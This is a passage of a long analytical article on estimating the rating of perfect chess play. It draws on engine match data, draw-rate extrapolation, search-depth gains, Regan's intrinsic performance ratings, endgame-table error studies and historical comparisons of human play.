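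Results against a stronger opponent can at least refute assumptions about engines. Older versions of Stockfish scored below 25% in fast games. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of an older version, one with a minute per game and the other with eight, plus small increments. The copy with less time scored 22%. Newer versions have scored higher. Stockfish 14, from 2021, scored about 40% against Stockfish 17, from 2024, when both had a minute per game and started from balanced openings.

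The minimum should be even higher with the two hours per game that Regan assumes. But these opponents were all versions of Stockfish, and a good score against them is weak evidence of how Stockfish would do against a strategy based on exact knowledge of which positions it misjudges.

### Extending the draw rate to 100%

Other estimates use the tendency of draws to become more common as playing strength rises. In *Perfect play*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Karlsson suggested plotting engines' draw rates against their ratings, fitting a curve and finding the rating at which it reaches 100%. If chess is a draw, the rating of perfect play should be at or above that rating.

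A participant called megamau tried this with CCRL's results, using only games between engines within 20 rating points of each other. A straight line reached a 100% draw rate at about 4400. A parabola fitted better, mainly because engines above 3000 drew more often than the line predicted. Kai Laskos suspected that many of these engines were related and that this inflated their draw rate, so he preferred the straight line. Norm Pollock, whose software had filtered the games, suggested also removing games between versions or derivatives of the same engine, which tend to evaluate positions similarly. Other guesses in *Perfect play* ranged from about 4000 to well above 6000.

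Jeremy Rutman, who blogs as doctorsplendiferous, fitted a line to humans and engines together and got 5237. Rutman offered this as a lower bound, because the curve should flatten as it approaches 100%. A commenter in the Lichess thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo* objected that the figure applies only to current opponents and would rise as engines improved.

Lower estimates have circulated for longer. A ChessBase reader recalled calculating around 2010 that a perfect player would be rated about 3800, based on how draws in engine games increased with longer time limits and higher ratings. The reader now thinks 3700 might be more accurate. Laskos extrapolated from games that the engine Komodo played against itself, and expected the draw rate to reach 100% at a CCRL rating of 3700–3800, where doubling the thinking time would bring no further gain.

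In November 2020 another participant pointed out that Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700 on CCRL's fast list and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games there. Laskos then withdrew the general estimate, writing in *Doubling of time control* that any such limit depends on the openings, the opponents, how the rating program treats draws and the kind of perfect engine assumed.

Stockfish 18 has since reached 3804 on one list of fast games, and its successor beats it. This shows that an engine rated in this range can still lose games to a better one. It doesn't strictly refute a figure from 2010 or 2017, because the overall level of ratings on a list can shift over the years.

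The choice of curve explains much of the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equal players draw 50% of their games at 3000 and 60% at 3200. A straight line through these points reaches 100% at 4000. If the odds of a draw instead grow by a factor of 1.5 every 200 points, the curve passes through the same two points but gives a draw rate of 88% at 4000. It reaches 99% at about 5270 and 99.9% at about 6410, and it never reaches 100%. The line is certainly wrong above 4000, where it gives draw rates over 100%, but this doesn't tell us which curve is right below 4000.

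In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), ChessBase co-founder Frederic Friedel argues for a ceiling of 4000 without fitting a curve. He starts from the view that chess is a draw. Once players calculate deeply enough to secure at least a draw, opponents of similar strength can no longer beat each other, which Friedel estimates happens at around 4000. The article includes a rating curve that levels off at 4000, but ChatGPT drew it after Friedel asked for a plateau at that height.

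The argument is a good reason to expect some limit, but it would work equally well with 3700 or 5000 in place of 4000, since Friedel doesn't calculate how deep a search has to be or what rating that depth would bring. The figure is also meaningful only within a specified rating pool. Stockfish 18 already has a rating of 4093 on one list, although that list is for Fischer random chess.

### Why draws between equals mislead

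All these estimates use games between players of about the same strength, whereas the rating of perfect play depends on results against a much stronger opponent. At the 2011 Candidates matches, 27 of the 30 regulation games were draws. If those players also drew 90% of their games against a perfect player, perfect play would be at most 35 points above them, but engines are already several hundred points above them.

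The same 70% draw rate between equal players is consistent with very different rating leads for a perfect player. Suppose each of two equal players makes a losing mistake in 60% of games and the opponent exploits a quarter of these mistakes. Each player then wins about 15% of the games, and about 70% are draws. A perfect opponent makes no mistakes and exploits all of the other player's, so the draw rate falls to 40%, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points. If the perfect opponent also chooses positions so difficult that the player makes a losing mistake in 98% of games, only 2% are draws and the lead grows to 798 points.

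The draw rate doesn't always rise with strength. Regan noted in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* that ten of the twelve regulation games between Anand and Gelfand in 2012 were draws, while the latest World Computer Chess Championship at the time had only 14 draws in 36 games. Another computer event that month had seven draws in 28 games. The programs were already much stronger than the two grandmasters.

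Regan's explanation was that programs had a "contempt" setting, which made them avoid drawish continuations, and that they had no fear of losing an important game. Unequal opponents probably contributed too. Whatever the reason, a single line like Rutman's through the draw rates of humans and engines combines groups that differ in more than strength.

### Gains from deeper search

Engines offer another way to estimate the ceiling, because a tester can make the same program stronger by letting it search deeper. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira had the engine Houdini 1.5a play about 24,000 games against itself at fixed search depths from 6 to 20 plies. Each extra ply added 66.3 rating points, measured relative to the 20-ply version. Ferreira estimated that version's rating on the human scale at 2894 by using the engine to analyse the quality of play at the 2013 Candidates Tournament.

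A typical human game lasts about 40 moves per side, or 80 plies. If every ply from the 20th to the 80th were worth 66.3 points, a search to the end of such a game would have a rating of

2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872.

The endpoint of 80 plies is arbitrary. Games between engines last longer, especially when nobody stops them early. In the Komodo test described below, each side made about 90 moves per game after the opening book, or 180 plies. Extending the same line that far gives a rating of about 13,500.

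The straight line is a more serious problem, since three-quarters of the plies in the extrapolation lie beyond the depths Ferreira tested. Ferreira already saw diminishing returns within the experiment, and a tester known as fastgm later measured them over a wider range. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm had Komodo 9.3 play itself in a series of 3,000-game matches from 1,500 openings, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. The shortest limit was ten seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the increment doubled along with the main time.

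The table combines the rating gains with the average search depths that fastgm later added in *Doubling of time control*. The last column shows the gain divided by the difference in depth between the two sides.

| Seconds per game | Average depth in plies | Gain from doubling | Gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 | 15.4 and 17.4 | 144 | 73 |
| 20 against 40 | 17.1 and 19.1 | 133 | 67 |
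| 40 against 80 | 18.9 and 20.7 | 112 | 61 |
| 80 against 160 | 20.5 and 22.5 | 101 | 52 |
| 160 against 320 | 22.3 and 24.3 | 93 | 46 |
| 320 against 640 | 24.3 and 26.3 | 73 | 36 |
| 640 against 1280 | 26.2 and 28.1 | 59 | 31 |
| 1280 against 2560 | 28.0 and 29.9 | 51 | 27 |

Ferreira's figure of 66 points per ply agrees well with Komodo's gain at depths of 17 to 20. Komodo's gain is less than half as large ten plies deeper, and the extrapolation continues for another fifty plies beyond that.

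One way to try to estimate the rating ceiling is to add up the shrinking gains. A forum member called Ajedrecista fitted a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, to Komodo's expected scores against the ten-second version. A curve that levelled off at a score of 100% overestimated the last measured rating gain by 195 points, while one that levelled off at 99.3% kept every error within about 20 points. The second curve limits the total gain to 863 points, 97 more than the slowest version had reached.

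Other reasonable curves give quite different answers. If the gain keeps falling by about 13 points with each doubling, it reaches zero after a few more doublings, and the remaining gains total only about 73 points. If it instead falls by about 14% each time, which fits the data slightly less well, about 320 points remain. Laskos added up Komodo's diminishing returns in another way and reached 4450 on CCRL's scale.

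The quality of play may improve faster than the ratings do. When fastgm published the results, Dann Corbit objected that an engine with an hour to think obviously finds better moves than one with a second. He saw the shrinking gains as a flaw in the Elo model. More thinking time also leads to more draws, which compress rating gaps.

### Thinking time in current engines

Stockfish's developers have measured the effect of extra time on much newer engines, and they repeated the measurements with different openings. Stockfish 17 always had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while Stockfish 14 had the same time or a multiple of it. Each match consisted of more than 70,000 games. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in rating points, as reported in *Useful data*.

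| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead of Stockfish 17, balanced openings | Lead of Stockfish 17, biased openings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.6 | 164.0 |
| 4 times as much | 19.2 | 88.1 |
| 6 times as much | 11.5 | 63.1 |
| 8 times as much | 7.1 | 46.4 |

Doubling Stockfish 14's time gave steeply diminishing returns from balanced openings but not from biased ones. From balanced openings, the first two doublings added about 26 points each, and the third added only 12. From biased openings, the first two added about 38 points each, and the third added about 42.

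Both results are far below Ferreira's line. When Stockfish 14 analyses the starting position, each doubling of positions searched adds about 2.3 plies between depths 20 and 40. At 66.3 points per ply, a doubling should add about 150 points, but the measured gains are between 12 and 42.

The comparison is rough, partly because a ply of displayed depth no longer represents a fixed amount of search. Modern engines cut some lines short and follow others well beyond the displayed depth. In an analysis of the starting position, Stockfish 10 had to search 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a displayed depth of 49. Stockfish 17 reached depth 50 after searching about 420 million positions, which a good home computer can do in minutes. Applied without adjustment, Ferreira's line would give Stockfish 17 a rating of almost 4900 at that depth.

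Two other comparisons suggest that extra time now adds fewer rating points than it used to. In the older match between two copies of Stockfish, the copy with eight times as much time led by 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Eight times as much time improved Stockfish 14's result against Stockfish 17 by only about 65 points from balanced openings, or 21 per doubling. The side with less time had a minute per game in both tests, but the openings and probably the hardware differed.

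The page *time odds matches* reports ratings for engines playing against themselves with between one and sixteen seconds. Over four successive doublings of the time, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points, while Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27. The rise at the end of Stockfish's series may be due to chance, since the slower versions played only 1,000 to 1,750 games each.

Stockfish's developers concluded that, contrary to common belief, longer games don't always narrow the rating gap between two engines. In tests of 40,000 games each, Stockfish 9's lead over Stockfish 8 grew from 58 points with ten seconds per game to 69 with a minute.

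Another measure of an engine's lead is how much extra time its opponent needs to match it. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds per game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, Stockfish 14 needs about sixteen times as much, by the developers' extrapolation. Stockfish 17's lead measured in time is therefore greater in the slower games, although its rating lead from balanced openings falls from 108 points to 72.

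A rating ceiling calculated from shrinking gains therefore describes only scores from the openings tested. If doubling the search time eventually stops improving scores from balanced openings, the engine may have stopped making losing mistakes there, or its opponent may no longer be able to exploit them. The biased openings show that extra search still improves play in harder positions.

The pace of progress gives some idea of how far away the higher estimates are. Rutman expected engine ratings to rise linearly, reaching 5200 in 2059, which would require gains of roughly 45 points a year from 2021. On the Computer Chess Index, which uses very long time limits, Stockfish gained 125 points between version 13 in February 2021 and version 18 in January 2026, or about 25 a year. Like the gains from thinking time, this figure reflects both better play and any rating compression caused by the list's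 openings.

### Upper bounds from random players

If chess is a draw, even a player who moves at random occasionally draws with a perfect opponent, so the perfect player's rating lead is finite. Suppose each position has 35 legal moves, only one of which preserves the draw, and the game lasts 40 moves per side. The random player then finds every drawing move with probability (1/35)^40, or about 1.7 × 10^−62. A draw is worth half a point, so the expected score is half this probability, which corresponds to a gap of about 24,800 points under the Elo formula. Random play once earned a rating of 477 in a tournament of deliberately odd programs, which would put perfect play at no more than about 25,300.

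A somewhat better player chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which always keeps the draw. The same calculation puts this player about 7,750 points below perfect play. Magnus Carlsen is surely stronger than this player, so adding the gap to his peak rating of 2882 gives an upper bound of about 10,600 for perfect play.

These calculations err on the high side in one respect, since most positions probably offer more than one drawing move. But the assumed game length makes them unreliable as upper bounds, because a perfect opponent can prolong the game to give the weaker player more chances to go wrong. With 64 moves per side, a more realistic length for engine games, the two gaps grow to about 39,600 and 12,300. doctorsplendiferous assumes 20 possible moves and a game of only 20 turns, which gives a gap of about 10,500 for random play. A strict bound would have to allow for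 games of nearly 6,000 moves, which are possible in principle under the fifty-move rule.

The starting ratings are doubtful too. About a third of the programs in the random player's tournament did worse than it, so its rating of 477 may reflect an unusually weak field. Adding a gap of thousands of points to any rating also assumes that the Elo formula holds at expected scores that no match could measure.

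The same arithmetic is more useful for strong players. If a player preserves the draw with probability p on each of n moves, the chance of holding a whole game is p^n and the perfect player's lead is

D = 400 × log10(2/p^n − 1).

The table gives the lead for games of 40 and 80 moves per side, rounded above 1,000 points.

| Chance of a sound move each turn | Perfect player's lead, 40 moves | Perfect player's lead, 80 moves |
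|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | 24,800 | 49,500 |
| 1 in 3 | 7,750 | 15,400 |
| 90% | 851 | 1,580 |
| 98% | 217 | 383 |
| 99% | 120 | 216 |
| 99.9% | 14 | 27 |

The same calculation can be applied to Regan's assumptions. In 40-move games, a human champion would need to find a sound move 90.7% of the time to draw one game in fifty, and Stockfish would need to do so 98.3% of the time to draw half. If the perfect opponent could stretch every game to 80 moves without making each move harder, Stockfish at 98.3% would draw only a quarter of its games, and the ceiling would rise from 191 to 338 points above Stockfish's rating.

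Players aren't equally likely to make a mistake on every move. A player may recapture a queen correctly every time and still go wrong in half of all difficult rook endgames. A perfect opponent who knew this would head for rook endgames, so the value of p estimated from ordinary games could be much too high.

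## Measuring moves against engines and endgame tables

A game has one result but dozens of decisions, so judging each move gives much more data than counting wins and draws. A professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 significant decisions. Judging moves also avoids guessing how often a player would draw against a perfect opponent. But it requires knowing which moves are right, and for positions with more than seven pieces, the only available guide is an engine, which can be wrong.

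### From average error to a rating

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a way to estimate a player's strength from moves alone. Regan turned it into a rating formula the following year. It works in five steps:

1. An engine, originally Rybka 3 searching 13 plies deep, evaluates up to 50 legal moves in each position. Regan leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.
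2. The difference between the best move and each alternative is scaled down when one side is ahead, because players are less sensitive to small losses there. A drop from 0.00 to −1.00 counts as 0.69, but a drop from +2.00 to +1.00 counts as only 0.41.
3. For players at each rating, Regan fits a formula that predicts how often they choose each move.
4. The fitted formula gives the average error that these players would make on a fixed set of positions, taken from world championship events between 2005 and 2007.
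5. A straight line through the results converts average error into a rating.

The formula in the third step has two parameters. If δ_i is the scaled difference between the best move and move i, then

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where y_i = exp(−(δ_i/s)^c).

Here p_0 is the probability of choosing the best move, p_i is the probability of choosing move i, and the probabilities add up to 1. A small s means the player notices small differences, and a large c means the player rarely chooses very bad moves. Suppose a level position has only two reasonable moves, one of which loses 0.65 pawns (a scaled difference of 0.5). With Regan and Haworth's values for 2006–2009, players rated 2700 choose the worse move about 14% of the time, and players rated 2200 about 20%.

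The line for converting average error into an intrinsic rating, or IPR, is

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error.

Players rated 2700 had an expected error of 0.0572 scaled pawns per move. Multiplying by 15,413 gives 882, so their intrinsic rating is 3571 − 882 = 2689, close to their actual 2700. With an average error of zero, the formula gives 3571, which Regan took as an estimate of the rating of perfect play.

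Regan fitted the line to players rated between 2200 and 2700, whose errors ranged from 0.0572 to 0.0883. To reach zero error, the line must extend beyond that range by almost twice the range's length, so it may give the wrong rating for perfect play even if it fits human players very well.

### How the estimate changes with the method

By 2016 Regan had analysed 2,926,802 positions from 48,416 games with Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7. In *When Data Serves Turkey*, he reported that unscaled errors put perfect play at no more than 3200. One engine list already rated the two engines at 3337 and 3354, which would imply that they were stronger than perfect play. Scaling the errors raised the estimate to about 3400.

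Scaling the errors is reasonable because, without it, players rated 2600 seem to lose twice as much per move when they are 0.75 pawns ahead as when the game is level. However, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variation with or without scaling, so someone who tried only unscaled errors could not have told from the fit that scaling moves the estimate by 200 points.

The estimate also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Regan analysed 10.6 million moves with Stockfish 9 for *A Strange Horizon* (2019). A straight-line fit put the rating for zero error below 3300, while a quadratic fit put it at about 3500.

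Regan has also measured how often players choose the engine's top-ranked move. Novices do so about 35% of the time and world champions more than 60%. In 2019, a quadratic curve fitted to these figures peaked at a rating of 3000, with just under 75% agreement, then fell to about 1950 for a player who always agreed with the engine, a result Regan called ludicrous.

A straight line gives a very different answer. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, had found that ratings below 2000 were too low, by as much as 400 points at the bottom of the scale. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan therefore fitted a line only to players above 2000. The line reached complete agreement with the engine's first choice at a rating of about 5400. When any of the engine's top three moves counted as agreement, the rating was about 4000.

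The table adds two results from Regan's 2025 seminar notes for the University at Buffalo.

| Year | Measure | Curve | Rating at "perfection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Scaled error | Line | 3571 |
| 2016 | Unscaled error | Line | At most 3200 |
| 2016 | Scaled error | Line | About 3400 |
| 2019 | Scaled error | Line | Below 3300 |
| 2019 | Scaled error | Quadratic | About 3500 |
| 2019 | Agreement with first choice | Quadratic | About 1950 |
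| 2023 | Agreement with first choice | Line | About 5400 |
| 2023 | Agreement with top three | Line | About 4000 |
| 2025 | Scaled error, games from July to December 2024 | Line | 3193 |
| 2025 | Scaled error, games from January 2025 | Quadratic | About 3500 |

Complete agreement with an engine is a poor definition of perfect play. Leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% to 80% of the time at Regan's settings, and the same engine often changes its choice when it searches longer. If many moves keep the draw, a perfect player has no reason to prefer a particular engine's first choice.

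Regan considers the rating at 75% agreement more plausible. The 2023 line runs from about −1000 for no agreement to 5400 for complete agreement, so 75% corresponds to 3800 and 80% to 4120. The 3800 figure matches the ceiling he derived from a guaranteed minimum score. But 75% is how often two imperfect engines agree, and nobody knows how often either would agree with a perfect player.

### What zero error means

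A reader called clumma objected in the comments on *When Data Serves Turkey* that the zero-error rating seems to describe the judging engine rather than perfect play. An engine that always plays its own first choice has zero error by its own evaluations, even when that choice loses a drawn game. A perfect player would have a positive error because the engine would sometimes prefer a different move.

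Regan replied that the figure estimates perfect play "as judged by the engine", and that the engine searched only to a depth of about 20 plies, which he thought gave it a strength of around 3000. The estimates of 3200 and 3400 were both higher, so they don't just reproduce the engine's rating. But this also counts against the straight line, because the engine has zero error by its own judgment and the line therefore overrates it by 200 to 400 points.

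Regan added that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the estimate. If the estimate simply measured the engine's strength, it should have risen. False errors, where the engine wrongly prefers another move, could explain the fall. A stronger engine finds fewer of them, so its estimate should be lower. If false errors added 0.01 to every player's average error, removing them would lower the 2012 estimate by 15413 × 0.01 = 154 points, from 3571 to 3417.

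Errors the engine overlooks can have the opposite effect. Strong players' mistakes are often subtle, so a shallow search probably misses more of them. That makes strong players look more accurate than they are, and the line reaches zero error at too low a rating. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate.

Another commenter suggested that random noise in the measured errors flattens the line and lowers the estimate, but this can't explain much of the difference between 3200 and 3400. The line accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so ordinary noise could have flattened it by at most 1%. For players rated around 2000, who are about 1,200 points below the lower estimate, correcting for this would add only about 12 points.

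A third commenter, Phille, argued that strong players sometimes choose moves that are hard for a human opponent to answer over moves that an engine rates higher. An engine counts these choices as errors even when they improve the player's results. Phille expected the estimate to rise if Regan used only balanced positions, where he thought the effect would be weakest.

The choice of engine also affects the ratings of individual players. In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016), Regan tried to convert Komodo's evaluations to Stockfish's scale. For players rated 2000, an advantage of 0.96 on Komodo's scale gave the same expected score, 70%, as 1.01 on Stockfish's. The conversion factor varied between about 0.96 and 1.06 depending on the players' ratings, although Regan had hoped that one factor would work for everyone. An uncertainty of 5% in the scale changes the intrinsic rating of a 2000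 player by about 70 points.

Regan estimates in his 2025 notes that the analysis behind all these figures has a rating between 3100 and 3200. He bases this partly on a match in which it scored over 75% against a version of Toga II that the engine's programmer rated at about 2900. A 75% score corresponds to a lead of 191 points, which gives 3091. Regan concludes that the method can distinguish levels of skill up to about 3100, and that any higher estimate needs other evidence.

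In 2019 Regan defended the extrapolation by arguing that the same line fits players rated between 1500 and 2500, whose moves the engine is certainly strong enough to evaluate. This supports the line within that range, but not extending it another thousand points. The method is much better at comparing human players, or at distinguishing humans from engines, than at estimating the rating of perfect play.

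### Human mistakes in solved positions

Endgame tables give a position's exact result under perfect play, whereas an engine's evaluation can be wrong. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan examined human moves in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result that the player could force.

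The researchers used about 200 million games from an amateur internet server and about a million from international tournaments. They left out positions where a mistake was impossible, including lost ones. For the amateurs, they used only games with three minutes per player. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

Mistakes became less common as ratings rose, but the improvement levelled off among the highest-rated players in each group, so extending a straight line to zero mistakes is risky. If the error rate falls by a fixed proportion with each additional 100 points, it never reaches zero, and no finite rating corresponds to perfect play.

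The difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's rating. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by β, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. They found that a simple formula roughly describes how often players go wrong:

mistake rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The number c is how many times more likely the player is to choose a given sound move than a given mistake. For a player who moves at random, c is 1 and the mistake rate is β. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The table shows the mistake rates the formula gives.

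| Legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs in fast games | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |
| 34 out of 35 | 69% | 25% |

The two groups differ in thinking time as well as skill, so the gap between them doesn't measure ability alone. Differences within each group show how much the position matters. Raising the share of available moves that were mistakes by 20 percentage points increased the amateurs' errors more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 erred more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were mistakes than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

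The researchers also trained a program to predict whether an amateur would make a mistake, using equal numbers of mistakes and sound moves. It was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left. Ratings were more useful for comparing players in exactly the same position, where accuracy rose to 62%.

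In a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones. The examples in the study were all forced wins where the worst possible result was a draw, so the players had no good reason to give up the win. The pattern remained among moves on which players spent more than the typical time.

These results give some idea of how much a perfect opponent could gain by steering towards difficult positions. According to the formula, a tournament player facing 35 legal moves with only one sound choice finds it about 75% of the time. The chance of making no mistake in 40 such positions in a row is about 1 in 120,000, which would give the opponent a rating lead of about 2,150 points. The real gain would be smaller, because no opponent could create such a difficult position on every move.

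### Engines against endgame tables

Engines normally use endgame tables when they can, but researchers can switch this off to test how well the engines play without them. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, had Leela Chess Zero choose one move in each of more than 20 million positions with three or four pieces. Haque also tested about 831,000 positions from a harder ending, queen and rook against queen. All the positions were wins or draws in which a mistake was possible.

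Leela's neural network can suggest a move immediately or guide a search that examines about one new position per simulation. The table shows how often Leela made a mistake that changed the result.

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

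With 1,600 simulations, Leela made 89 mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 232,000. In the five-piece ending, it made a mistake in about one position in 3,600, and it erred far more often in drawn positions (0.105%) than in won ones (0.011%).

Training made as much difference as search. Haque also tested an early version of the network, with little training beyond random play. Without search, it made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions. With 1,600 simulations, the rate fell to 0.39%, still higher than the fully trained network's rate without search.

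More search doesn't always improve Leela's choice of move at once. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes a pawn-against-rook ending in which Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning king move. In a five-piece ending, Haque found that Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until it had completed about 80,000.

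*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines in 17 types of ending with three to five pieces. The table shows their error rates without search.

| Positions | Stockfish 15.1 | Leela 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| All winning positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, winning | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.5% | 3.6% |
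| Queen and rook against pawn, winning | 0.26% | 1.14% |

Stockfish made fewer mistakes than Leela in three-piece endings and most five-piece endings, while Leela made fewer in most four-piece endings. Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. In the ending with a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in winning positions came when White was attacking the pawn, Black's only piece besides the king.

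These figures don't show which engine is stronger in normal play. Stockfish's small network is designed for a search that examines a huge number of positions, so its suggestions without search reveal little about its usual play. When Sadmine and colleagues let both engines search 400 positions in four of the harder tests, both made far fewer mistakes and the gap narrowed, though Leela still did better.

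The settings may also have made the engines weaker than usual. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting allowed. In the four endings with four pieces that both studies tested, Leela's error rate without search was about 4 to 33 times as high in their study as in Haque's. Leela also made some mistakes with a queen or a rook against a lone king, where Haque had found none. The strength setting or a different network could explain these differences.

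### From a few pieces to a full board

If Leela made mistakes in only 0.028% of positions in ordinary games, it would play 40 moves without a mistake about 99% of the time. By the calculation used for random players, a perfect opponent would then be rated only about 4 points higher. Match results show that this estimate is far too optimistic. In the final of season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela made a serious mistake in at least 19 of the 50 game pairs. At 0.028% per move, one would expect only two or three mistakes in the whole match, even if each game lasted 90 moves.

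The organisers chose difficult openings for that match, so its error rate is higher than in games from the normal starting position. But Leela had much more time to think than in Haque's tests. At the speed of the similar program AlphaZero, 1,600 simulations would take about a fiftieth of a second.

Error rates also rise steeply as pieces are added. Without search, Leela's rate was about eight times as high with five pieces as with four. With 1,600 simulations, it was about 65 times as high, because the search corrected almost every mistake in the smaller endings but a smaller share in the larger one. Part of the increase comes from Haque's choice of a difficult five-piece ending. The rate without search can't keep growing eightfold with each added piece, since it would exceed 100% at seven pieces.

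When only a few pieces are left, a search can often reach the end of the game, in which case its result no longer depends on the network's evaluation. Haque found that 400 simulations corrected all the network's mistakes in four-piece positions where winning, or punishing a mistake, took only a few moves. The remaining mistakes were in longer endings. From the opening or middlegame, a search almost never reaches the end of every important line.

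Other differences make the endgame tests harder than real games. Haque tested every distinct legal position of the chosen type, or a random sample of them, including many that sensible players would never reach. Leela learned by playing against itself. Without search, it made more mistakes in kinds of position that were rare in the tables, and presumably rare in its training too. It may therefore play common middlegame positions better than strange endings with the same number of sound moves.

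*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in Go, using late positions that a mathematical program can solve exactly. In 120 positions where White could win by half a point, the exact program won every game as White. The leading Go program KataGo, searching 100 positions per move, lost 11 of the 120. In a separate set of problems, increasing the search to more than 100,000 positions brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

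The same talk concludes that nobody can currently measure how far engines are from perfect play in full games of chess or Go. Endgame tests prove that engines playing without tables still make mistakes, but no known method converts their error rates into a rating for perfect play.

### How much the best humans have improved

Move quality is more useful for comparing humans over time because the same engine can evaluate games from every period. Regan and Haworth compared players with the same ratings in 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. Players rated 2500 had average scaled errors of 0.068, 0.069 and 0.071 respectively. A rating of 2500 therefore meant about the same quality of play throughout, despite a common belief that ratings had become inflated.

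This suggests the elite became much larger. In the 1970s, only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700. By the 2000s, usually 30 or more players did. If a given rating reflected the same strength in both periods, these players were better than everyone in the 1970s except Fischer and Karpov.

Regan also calculated intrinsic ratings for world championship matches. The table gives a selection, with ranges that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The 2016 figure comes from *When Data Serves Turkey*, which uses a later version of the model but the same engine.

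| Match | Intrinsic rating of both players together | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1886 Steinitz–Zukertort | 2338 | 2154–2523 |
| 1894 Lasker–Steinitz | 2424 | 2271–2576 |
| 1927 Alekhine–Capablanca | 2770 | 2678–2861 |
| 1937 Euwe–Alekhine | 2400 | 2251–2550 |
| 1972 Fischer–Spassky | 2646 | 2505–2787 |
| 1984–85 Karpov–Kasparov | 2810 | 2727–2894 |
| 1986 Kasparov–Karpov | 2841 | 2732–2951 |
| 2016 Carlsen–Karjakin | 2865 | 2775–2955 |

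By the 2012 formula, the average error fell about 40%, from 0.080 in 1886 to 0.047 in 1986. The decline was not steady, and the 1927 match scores higher than the 1972 match. The difference between 1986 and 2016 is much smaller than the uncertainty. When Regan judged the 2016 match with Komodo instead, the rating fell to 2790.

Play in the best tournaments improved more steadily. New York 1927 has an intrinsic rating of 2579, the AVRO tournament of 1938 has 2605, and 21 top events between 1996 and 2012 have a combined rating of 2742. The typical participant in an elite event had therefore improved by about 140 to 160 points since before the Second World War, although the best players of 1927 had already reached a level similar to the modern one in their title match.

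Sonas's ratings, which are based on results, put Paul Morphy, the leading player of the late 1850s, and Wilhelm Steinitz well above 2700. Regan's figures for the same games, which are based on the quality of the moves, are below 2500. Both can be right, since Sonas measures how far the two players were ahead of their contemporaries.

Quiet games can inflate an intrinsic rating. In the 1984–85 match between Karpov and Kasparov, the intrinsic rating was 2588 for the first nine games and 3002 for games 10 to 29, nearly all of which were draws. Regan could analyse about 65 moves per game in the first group, counting both players, and 41 in the second. The players may have improved after the first nine games, but their games were also shorter, which probably gave them fewer difficult decisions.

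Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used a larger sample and a simpler measure in *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*. They compared the moves of world champions and their opponents with an engine's recommendations. According to Scimex, the data included more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 games played between 1890 and 2014. The quality of play rose over the whole period. Individual players improved quickly until their early twenties and peaked at about 35.

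Strittmatter and colleagues found that later generations reached a high level at younger ages, and that the change depended on when players were born rather than when they played. In a chart from the study, which Stafford reproduces in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the share of moves that match the engine's choice rises faster for players born after about 1980. These players were the first who could train with strong engines at home while still learning. The timing fits the idea that engines helped, but more early experience and better coaching could have had the same effect.

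Some of the measured improvement comes from memory. Regan skips only the first eight moves of each game, and modern professionals often prepare much further with an engine. If a player has memorised the first 15 moves, Regan's method counts seven of them as the player's own decisions.

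## Handicap games, changed rules and games with few draws

The rating ceilings calculated so far apply to games that start with equal forces, where a weaker player who avoids serious mistakes gets at least a draw. In a handicap game, or game at odds, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Nearly everyone believes that starting without a knight loses against perfect play, so the stronger side can score only if the opponent makes a mistake. Ordinary engines are not designed to cause mistakes, so they are poor at giving odds.

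### An amateur against Stockfish

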